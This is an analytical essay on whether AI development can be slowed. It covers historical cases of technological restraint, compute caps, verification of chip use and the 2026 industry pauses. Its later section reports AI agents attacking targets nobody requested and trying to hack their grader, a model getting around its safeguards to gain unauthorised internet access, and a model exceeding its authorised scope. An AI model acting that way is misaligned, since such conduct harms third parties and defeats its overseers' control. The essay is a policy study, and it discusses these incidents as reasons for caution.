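The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay vary widely. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing.

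Other technologies came late even though nobody held them back. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody saw the opportunity. This is evidence that a useful invention can take a long time to appear, but it doesn't show that people can refuse one they want.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, is narrower, covering only cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then study the promising ones. Because they look for successes, their cases can show how restraint works but not how often it happens. Restraint may also be harder in these cases than with AI, because an AI catastrophe could kill the people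 who caused it, which gives them a selfish reason to stop.

By late 2023, AI Impacts had investigated only three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the Earth, for example by dispersing particles high in the atmosphere) and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen others as plausible cases. Rick Korzekwa summarises the three investigated cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* He thinks challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Yet nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had passed conventional trials.

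Grace has a looser list of valuable technologies that she guesses have advanced or spread much more slowly than they could have because of safety or ethical concerns. It includes fracking, genetically modified food, recreational drugs and a great deal of medicine. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace also mentions the pioneers of recombinant DNA, who organised a moratorium on their own experiments and then agreed on rules for resuming them. Most of her examples are slowdowns, so they count more against the no-slowing claim than the no-stopping claim.

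### Why the cases are hard to count

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because technologies that nobody built leave few records. People remember new weapons and failed treaties more readily than cancelled designs. Later observers may also assume that a state dropped a weapon because it could never have worked, even if officials at the time thought it might.

The opposite mistake is to count a technology as resisted when it was just a worse product. Maas lists early electric cars among the technologies that were held back, and blames their decline on their image. One reader of his essay found this deeply implausible, because batteries couldn't compete with petrol until recently. Their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Another reader replied that the two explanations overlap, since people thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they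 made shorter journeys and didn't need cranking by hand. Both readers may have a point, but if most buyers rejected electric cars for their short range, the case isn't evidence of whether a society can refuse a technology that works better.

Nobody knows how many of Maas's 160 cases were just poor investments, or how many real cases historians have missed. If half were poor investments and historians had found only one real case in four, the true number would be 320. If nine in ten were poor investments and historians had missed none, it would be 16. A handful of well-studied cases is therefore more useful than the total.

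Korzekwa's main doubt about the cases he summarises is who could have captured the technologies' value. If nuclear power's benefits are mostly cleaner air for everyone, a company gives up little by not building a reactor. This explanation works less well for geoengineering, whose possible benefits Korzekwa puts at $1–10 trillion a year and whose cost he puts at $1–10 billion. If countries shared the benefits in proportion to their income, then even with the lowest benefit and the highest cost, any country with more than 1% of the world economy would gain by paying the whole bill itself.

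No country has done so. Global warming is not yet costly enough to make that surprising, but that doesn't explain why scientists did so little research. Korzekwa attributes the neglect to opposition from climate scientists and activists, who treated the subject as taboo. The taboo was fragile, though. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

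### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the hardest test of whether a technology can be held back, because it gave its owners an enormous military advantage. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, ten of which acquired deliverable weapons. Maas puts the number of programmes undertaken or considered at about 31 to 38 and says states abandoned most of them.

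That is true of the whole group, but the group includes governments that did little more than consider the idea. Seventeen countries launched programmes, or sixteen according to another summary of Bleek's paper, so about 60% of them ended up with weapons. Most governments that held back did so before committing themselves. South Africa was an exception. It developed a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s, according to Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*.

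Many states also held back partly because of outside pressure. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the spread of nuclear weapons by the interactions between suppliers of the technology, buyers and states that try to block the sales. The United States and the Soviet Union did much of this blocking, even as their rivalry drove them both to build huge arsenals. Pressure from a great power is different from self-restraint, but it still shows that states can hold a technology back.

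The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was weak at first. An account on the history site Bunk compares it in its early years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". The treaty lacked effective verification, and the states that stayed out included France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

Fear that nuclear weapons would spread helped to limit their spread. Since the start of the nuclear age, officials have worried that countries with nuclear power stations would go on to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that their response made this less likely. Outsiders are more likely to detect secret weapons work in a country with a civilian programme, and such a country has more to lose from sanctions. The paper calls the original fear at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy". This suggests that although belief in an AI race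 could intensify it, fear of a danger can also lead governments to prevent it.

The restraint has always been partial and may now be weakening. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish arms and conflict institute SIPRI, reports that nine states had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. China has about 620 and is expanding its arsenal fastest. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February, and in May a third successive review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. SIPRI expects the long decline in the world total to reverse. The bomb is therefore good evidence that somebody will build a technology that gives a decisive military advantage. But more than eighty years after the first test, most countries that considered building one still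 don't have it.

### Biological weapons

States went further with biological weapons and tried to ban them for everyone. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme, warning that the weapons' effects could be uncontrollable, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on how societies have halted technologies, points out that no country now openly has a biological weapons programme.

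The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly continued its weapons program. It hid much of the work in institutes that claimed to do civilian research, and the convention gave nobody the power to inspect them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

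So the ban failed for about twenty years in one of the two countries that mattered most. Someone who believes such technologies can't be stopped can fairly say that the Soviet leaders behaved as Vinge would have predicted. But the United States did not restart its offensive programme, even though American officials suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. Nuclear weapons made this restraint easier, because a country that could already destroy its enemy had little need for biological weapons.

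The case also shows that a ban depends heavily on inspection. A laboratory that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines. A ban on any activity that small groups can disguise this way will be hard to enforce, however many governments sign it.

### Cloning and gene-edited babies

Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human baby. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, although they have no explicit agreement to hold back and the technology might make them more competitive. Governments and scientists have objected mainly that the procedures are unsafe, that the children cannot consent, and that parents might start choosing their children's traits.

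One scientist is known to have broken the restraint on editing embryos. In 2018 He Jiankui, who worked in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, edited embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. The experiment produced twin girls and later a third child. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. According to Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, a Bulgarian report on an interview he gave to *The New York Times* in 2026, he has lost his passport but now lives in a government-backed research park near Beijing. He says he is editing genes again, but only in mice. Benjamin Hurlbut, an American academic who has known him for years, thinks China sees him as a potential asset. If Hurlbut is right, China's disapproval may not last.

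Commercial pressure is also growing in the United States. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups that were considering editing embryos for use in pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics. In June, researchers edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, according to *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026).

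By late September, Origin Genomics was testing its technology for repairing defective genes on cells in New York. The company hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*. The law still forbids making babies from edited embryos, but companies now have investors, staff and a product they would like to sell. If the restraint breaks down, the cause may be legal changes requested by patients and companies rather than another scientist working in secret.

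### Mirror life

Most of the molecules that life depends on have mirror-image left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria rely on recognising molecular shapes, so they might fail to stop it.

Nobody has made a mirror organism. In December 2024, 38 experts, including two Nobel laureates, published an article in *Science* recommending that nobody should, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* reports that the group couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The experts saw limited benefits, because chemists could make useful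 mirror molecules in other ways. They estimated that the first mirror microbe was at least a decade away.

Some of the scientists were giving up their own plans. Kate Adamala, the article's lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a major American grant for mirror-cell research. In May 2026, Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reported that the moratorium had held so far, and gave five reasons:

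- Researchers in the field accepted that nobody could contain the damage.
- Investors had not put money into the dangerous work.
- So few people worked on it that they could reach an agreement.
- No government thought its standing depended on winning a race.
- The leading scientists were willing to give up their own projects.

The article suggests that all five were necessary. One case can't show that, and states limited the spread of nuclear weapons without several of them.

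Support for the halt has since broadened. A June 2026 paper by Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, discussed in Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out*, concludes that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh any benefits. Wain-Hobson describes the two as fierce supporters of gain-of-function research, which gives infectious agents new abilities, so they do not oppose every dangerous experiment. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, the American research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life. Specialists and regulators met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem.

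Much of this is still advice. In October, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* still called for global rules and screening of DNA and RNA orders. Scientists are also unsure how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be, since the structure that hides it from immune systems might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Researchers have given up little so far by holding back, and their restraint won't really be tested unless the work gets easy. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on mirror-image systems, supported caution but doubted that anyone could synthesise a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

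### Mechanize's criterion

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, decide which of these cases matter by asking whether the technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it. They claim that efforts to prevent such a technology will fail unless it has good, cheap substitutes, but concede that people may be able to delay or regulate it.

They also mention three attempts that failed to hold a technology back. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

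In all three cases, however, the technology already existed and governments were trying to control its spread. *Muddling Along* argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation, because innovation depends on a few places with the right people, money and institutions, while copying is easier. By its count, only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently. These failures are therefore a better guide to what would happen after someone built a dangerous AI system than to whether governments could prevent that.

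The table applies Mechanize's criterion to the four cases.

| Technology | Quick, overwhelming advantage? | Substitute? | What the criterion implies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Perhaps a nuclear-armed ally | Restraint fails | Ten states built them, and 21 others considered it |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Restraint can work | Open programmes ended, but the Soviet Union cheated |
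| Cloning and embryo editing | Slow for a country, faster for a clinic | Embryo screening for many inherited diseases | Restraint can work | No confirmed clones and three known edited children |
| Mirror life | None known | Other ways to make mirror molecules | Restraint can work | Nobody has made it |

The criterion fits the arrival of the bomb, but it fits the countries that held back less well. It could explain the restraint of Germany and Japan by counting American protection as a substitute for a bomb, but then it is hard to say in advance what would not count as a substitute. The Soviet biological programme is also a problem, because the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and, under this criterion, should have found anthrax easy to give up.

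Barnett and his co-founders dismiss the example of human cloning because it would take decades, if not centuries, to deliver a meaningful advantage. This is reasonable for a government that discounts future benefits. At 5% a year, a benefit that arrives in 25 years is worth only 30% of its eventual value today, and at 10% it is worth 9%. But a clinic that sold embryo editing would collect its fee within months. How soon an advantage arrives depends on who receives it, and the criterion doesn't specify whose advantage counts.

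More seriously, people can apply the criterion after they know the result. Barnett and his co-founders say nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity could replace it. But in 1973 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. The same fuels were available in 1973, so anyone applying the criterion then would have had to reject the official forecast.

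A fair test would need numbers fixed beforehand, such as how soon a technology repays its adopters and how much the best substitute costs. Embryo editing could serve as a test case. If slow returns make restraint easy, the bans on it should last for decades. If several countries lift their bans within a few years because clinics and parents want the procedure, the criterion will have left out the pressure that mattered.

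The criterion doesn't settle the main disputes about AI. AI could bring its adopters overwhelming advantages, unless they lose control of it or narrower systems do most of the same work more safely. *Muddling Along* adds that governments are being promised economic gains without knowing how large they will be. That point was stronger in 2023, before AI companies' revenues had grown so much.

The concession about delay may matter more than the criterion itself. *Muddling Along* describes global pauses that have mostly lasted about 50 years, and acknowledges that there is much less evidence for pauses of 1,000 years. Fifty years is longer than most careers and far longer than most people who want to slow AI are asking for, though a defender of the no-stopping claim can still call it a mere delay.

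### Which of these features AI shares

Maas warned against too much optimism about restraining AI. He found that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned no money during development. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. He judged these conditions absent or weaker in AI. The other cases suggest several more conditions that made restraint easier.

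| Feature that favoured restraint | Example | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| No profitable products along the way | Mirror life | No, companies sell each new model |
| A small field that can agree among itself | Mirror life | No, though few companies work at the frontier |
| No state that depends on winning | Mirror life | No |
| Public aversion | Human cloning, nuclear power | Partly, and probably more than in 2022 |
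| Large, conspicuous facilities | Nuclear power | Yes, for training the leading models |
| Few suppliers of essential parts | Nuclear weapons | Yes, for advanced chips |
| A clear line between allowed and forbidden work | Human cloning | Mostly no |
| Limited harm from a single violation | Nuclear power | Perhaps not |

Maas wrote in August 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Since then, local residents have blocked data centres and prominent scientists have called for limits. But AI has also attracted far more money. A company with paying customers would lose income as soon as it stopped, whereas the researchers who renounced mirror bacteria had no customers.

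Governments could regulate AI without persuading each of the hundreds of thousands of people who work on it. *Muddling Along* points out that at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so governments could regulate those companies. The equipment is expensive and fairly easy to track, like a nuclear reactor's and unlike a germ laboratory's. Inspectors would still have to know what the machines were doing. Korzekwa notes that people building a nuclear plant are soon detected, while a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine.

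AI also leaves less room for failure. The world survived the Soviet biological weapons programme and the birth of three gene-edited children. Two badly run nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but Korzekwa points out that if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough. A state that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a thief who copies a finished AI model needs only computers to run it.

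A long halt might become easier to maintain, because people who stop building a technology also stop getting better at it. No American reactor begun after 1978 was completed until 2023, and *Muddling Along* says that countries building reactors today still use designs developed before 1970. It expects that AI algorithms would likewise improve much more slowly once money and talent moved elsewhere, so dangerous systems would still need large numbers of chips. Korzekwa is less sure, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems more capable in private without selling them. A ban on selling AI products would then do little to slow the research, and any rule meant to hold AI back would have to cover what companies train and run in their own data centres.

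## What slowing AI would require

Slowing AI requires someone to choose what to limit, find everyone who could exceed the limit, check that they comply, and respond when they do not. A company that pauses alone can skip most of these steps because it controls only itself. Companies that agree to pause together need some way to check on one another. Governments that enforce a limit have to take all four steps, but they can also bind companies that would never have volunteered. Vinge's objection to bans applies mainly to a company that pauses alone.

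### Choosing what to limit

A limit on training compute is the easiest to apply in advance. A regulator can calculate the size of a training run before it starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned running time. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed such a cap worldwide as part of a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would rather limit what models can do. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants an agency to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He has not proposed any levels. Capability thresholds stay meaningful when developers learn to do more with less computation. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and by then somebody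 could steal it, so the agency would have to test models repeatedly during training or extrapolate from smaller ones.

OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and letting the limits rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI favours using perplexity to set the limits, a measure that Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes as the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ.

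Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one piece at a time. If the model gives the correct pieces an average probability of 1/10 (a geometric mean), its perplexity is 10. Better models score lower, but the score also depends on the size of the pieces, which can be shorter than a word and vary between companies. Suppose one model reads a passage as 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 10, while another reads it as 200 smaller pieces and has a perplexity of 3.16. Both give the whole passage a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so they predict it equally well despite their different scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently and that their figures are hard to compare, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A shared limit would need a standard method and a test text that no company had trained on.

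Amodei also wants to limit how quickly AI can improve itself. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could use it for safety work but not to develop the next frontier models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this limit, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

How much this slows a company depends on how useful the new model is, since researchers can keep working with the old one. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of D days sets the company back by

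D × (1 − 1/s)

If s is 1.15, a 90-day wait delays progress by about 12 days and a 14-day wait by about two. If s is 2, the delays are 45 days and seven. A waiting period does little while AI contributes little to research, and it slows progress most when the feedback loop is strongest. The delay can never exceed the wait itself, so a 14-day rule delays progress by at most two weeks per model.

### Finding who could exceed it

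Most detailed proposals focus on advanced chips, because only a few companies can make them and training a leading model takes so many. The main current treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications available. Verification is central to the proposal because the two countries do not trust each other.

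Large training runs are hard to hide. The table shows what runs of different sizes would require if they lasted 90 days and used Nvidia's B200 chips at 40% of their full speed. The electricity figures cover only the chips, at about one kilowatt each.

| Operations in the training run | Chips | Power | Comparable electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 1.4 million | 1,400 megawatts | The output of a large nuclear reactor |
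| 10²⁶ | 14,000 | 14 megawatts | More than 10,000 American homes |
| 10²⁴ | 140 | 0.14 megawatts | A little over 100 American homes |

Grid operators would know about a site that drew as much power as a reactor produces. They would probably notice one that drew 14 megawatts, though they might not know what it was for. The hardware for the smallest run in the table would fit in an ordinary building. So the lower the limit, the less inspectors can rely on electricity use and the more they need to know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, draws on research into data-centre cooling, chip ownership and methods of confirming a chip's location.

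Inspectors could miss chips that manufacturers sold before anyone kept records. At the middle size in the table, a country would have to hide 14,000 chips, which is hard if inspectors have sales figures. At the smallest size, 140 missing chips could go unnoticed in the records.

### Checking what the chips do

A data centre's location does not show whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a process that starts by excluding sites with too few chips, or the wrong types, for a large training run. Inspectors would confirm the chip counts in person and continue monitoring. At the remaining sites, they would need to allow some kinds of work and rule out others.

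They could do this by repeating part of the work. Suppose the operator records the programs and data for everything its chips did, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen samples on computers they trust. If a share f of the samples would expose a lie, the chance of missing the lie in n samples is (1 − f)ⁿ. An operator who falsified 5% of the record would have only about a 5% chance of passing 60 checks. This works only for chips the operator has declared, so inspectors also need to count the chips.

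Another method is to classify the work from measurements such as a chip's activity, without seeing the company's code. That protects trade secrets better, but an operator could try to disguise training as something else. Future chips might also have built-in limits that let them run models but make them very inefficient for training. Some chips now sold for running models lack strong enough limits.

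The weakest point is distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model. If engineers get good enough at it, a hundred sites with 140 chips each could do the work of one site with 14,000, and inspectors would miss it because they had exempted each site as too small. To address this, the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would also ban research that makes compliance harder to verify.

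People inside the companies can check things that can't be learned from the chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that evaluators have not received everything promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. A country would have even more to protect from a rival's inspectors.

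### Responding to violations

Penalties for forbidden training runs have to outweigh the gain from cheating, and inspectors have to find a run while it can still be switched off. A penalty imposed after training has finished may be too late, because the finished model can be copied. If a run takes 90 days, an operator who is inspected once a year has a good chance of finishing it before the next inspection.

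Within a country, regulators could order a slowdown. Amodei's proposed law would let them block the training and internal use of AI models as well as commercial releases. According to UA.News, OpenAI has not explained what role governments would have or what would happen to companies that broke its proposed standards.

The easiest penalty for one country to impose on another is cutting off its supply of chips, which governments already do to some extent. Diario TI reports that new American rules on remote access to chips led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia. Trade restrictions would have less effect on a country that made its own advanced chips or had stockpiled enough of them. MIRI's plan also requires China and the United States to accept limits on themselves as well as on others, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

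### When a fixed limit stops working

The strongest objection based on efficiency applies even if nobody cheats. A cap on training compute limits the number of operations, but algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, so developers can reach the same capability with less and less training compute. If a dangerous capability now needs k times the permitted compute, and efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the capability comes within the limit after

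t = ln k ÷ ln g years

Estimates of g vary widely. In 2024, a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI put it at about 3 for language models. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at about 6, and MIRI suggested it might be as high as 60. The table shows how long a cap would delay a capability that needs 100 times the permitted compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fixed cap | Cap halved every year |
|---|---|---|
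| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |

Regulators can respond to efficiency gains by lowering the cap. Halving it each year adds seven years to the delay if efficiency triples annually, but only about three months if it rises sixtyfold. To keep pace with sixtyfold gains, regulators would have to lower the cap from 10²⁶ operations to about 3 × 10²² in two years. A handful of chips could perform that many operations, so a government would have to inspect ordinary offices to enforce the cap.

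Researchers need computers to test ideas for making AI more efficient, so a limit on experiments as well as final training runs would also slow algorithmic progress. If it reduced the yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a fixed cap on computing would hold for 11.4 years instead of 2.6. Nobody knows whether the reduction would be that large. Researchers can test some improvements on small models and work out others on paper.

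The highest estimates may also be a poor guide to what would happen under a treaty. Developers can usually reproduce a capability with fewer resources more easily once someone has shown that it is possible, especially if they can learn from the larger model's outputs. A treaty that prevented anyone from building the larger model would deprive them of that help, unless it began after a dangerous model already existed.

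The objection holds for a cap that governments set once and never change. But even a fixed cap could still delay AI usefully, since those in the table last from one to four years. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

### Stored-up progress

Another objection is that a pause only delays progress, which then arrives all at once. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. With a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, developers get the equivalent of 15 times as much computation each year. Suppose a law bans large training runs for two years, but companies keep buying chips and improving their methods at the usual rate. When the ban ends, they can immediately use the equivalent of 225 times as much computation as before it. They return to the path they would have followed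 without the ban, and society has missed the chance to learn from the models in between.

A ban that also slows investment and research would cause a lasting delay. Suppose growth falls from 15-fold to about fourfold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. When a two-year ban ends, the jump is then only 15-fold, and developers remain a year behind the old path. In general, the lasting delay is the length of the ban multiplied by the share of growth it prevents. Companies would have much less reason to buy chips for training if they did not expect to be allowed to use them. But they would still want chips to run existing models, and could later use many of those chips for training.

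Regulators can limit the jump by raising the cap in steps instead of removing it all at once. This takes longer, and regulators must keep enforcing the cap while companies have unused capacity and are most tempted to cheat. The objection is therefore a better reason to include chips and research in a slowdown than to not attempt one.

Grace lists a related argument, that safety research works best on systems close to the dangerous ones, so developers should get as near as they can and then stop. Amodei similarly thinks the pause many people called for in 2023 made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers now have dangerous behaviour to study. But people who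 wait for the best moment to stop have to recognise it and be able to stop quickly.

### What companies did alone in 2026

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the behavior to expect from a company acting alone if the inevitability argument is right.

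Several months later, accidents did more to slow AI than pledges had. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that the agents hit targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet. In August OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Both companies then resumed most of the work.

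Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that summer to a yellow flag in a Formula One race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement.

OpenAI paused again in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI says the pause came at a "real competitive cost". It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in tests, Reuters reported. By the end of November, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which was rated high for its ability to contribute to self-improvement, according to Diario TI. So the pause did not keep OpenAI from developing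 more capable models for long.

Anthropic then announced a pause, which it said was not a response to any incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, argued that people must slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". The company postponed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to at least January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

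The pause was only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, ahead of its November share offering, and it released new models in September and November. The post accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work during its 14-day wait.

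These pauses show that companies will sometimes give up time and money even with competitors close behind. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei thinks this probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. The pauses do not show that one company can delay the whole field. Diario TI reports that leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, so a rival can overtake a company that waits much longer. The companies that pause are also likely to be the most cautious, so the lead then passes to a less careful one. Grace reports that Scott Alexander had a similar worry, that campaigning for a slowdown would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies.

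Financial pressure can also favour slower development. Each new generation of models costs far more than the last, and Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down would help the laboratories by showing investors a clearer path to profit. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with Amodei and Altman about the need to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips used to develop models, and would receive fewer orders if there were fewer new models.

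### Coordinated pauses

Under most proposals in 2026, companies would slow down together. More than 1,100 people who work in AI signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei used the phrase in his September essay. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. OpenAI wrote in November that shared standards would let progress continue without putting more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

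The agreement of so many rivals is evidence that not all of them want to race. But competition law may prevent them from coordinating a slowdown, because authorities could treat such an arrangement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Amodei also thinks some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

A single company can also undermine voluntary coordination by staying out. Amodei concluded in November that self-regulation was not enough and that compliance should be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Critics doubt how committed Anthropic is to this. A draft bill from the company that became public in October would have overridden state laws, whereas Amodei writes in his essay that states should generally be free to go further than federal law. According to UA.News, one of the company's main lobbyists has promised to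 revise the draft.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry should not police itself at all. He writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because funding steers emerging technologies and regulation can redirect that funding. He sees a conflict of interest in Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race, since Amodei's company was winning it at the time. That conflict is a reason for someone else to write the rules, but it does not make a slowdown less feasible. A law that the leading companies have already said they want may be easier to pass.

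### Governments

There is no enforced international limit on AI training. The Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". That month he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. At the end of November, Lotz reported that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. So far, U.S. states have led on AI regulation.

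The United States and China have at least started talking about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes American plans for a meeting in Shenzhen that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Bessent said both would keep competing.

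An incident channel does not limit anyone's training, but it could help with a later agreement. Governments that report accidents to each other learn more about shared dangers, and common tests would give them a way to define a threshold. None of this is evidence yet that either government would let the other inspect its data centres.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the first reason seems to assume that China would continue while America stopped. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. If not, Amodei's real objection is that a pause is undesirable, which has little to do with China.

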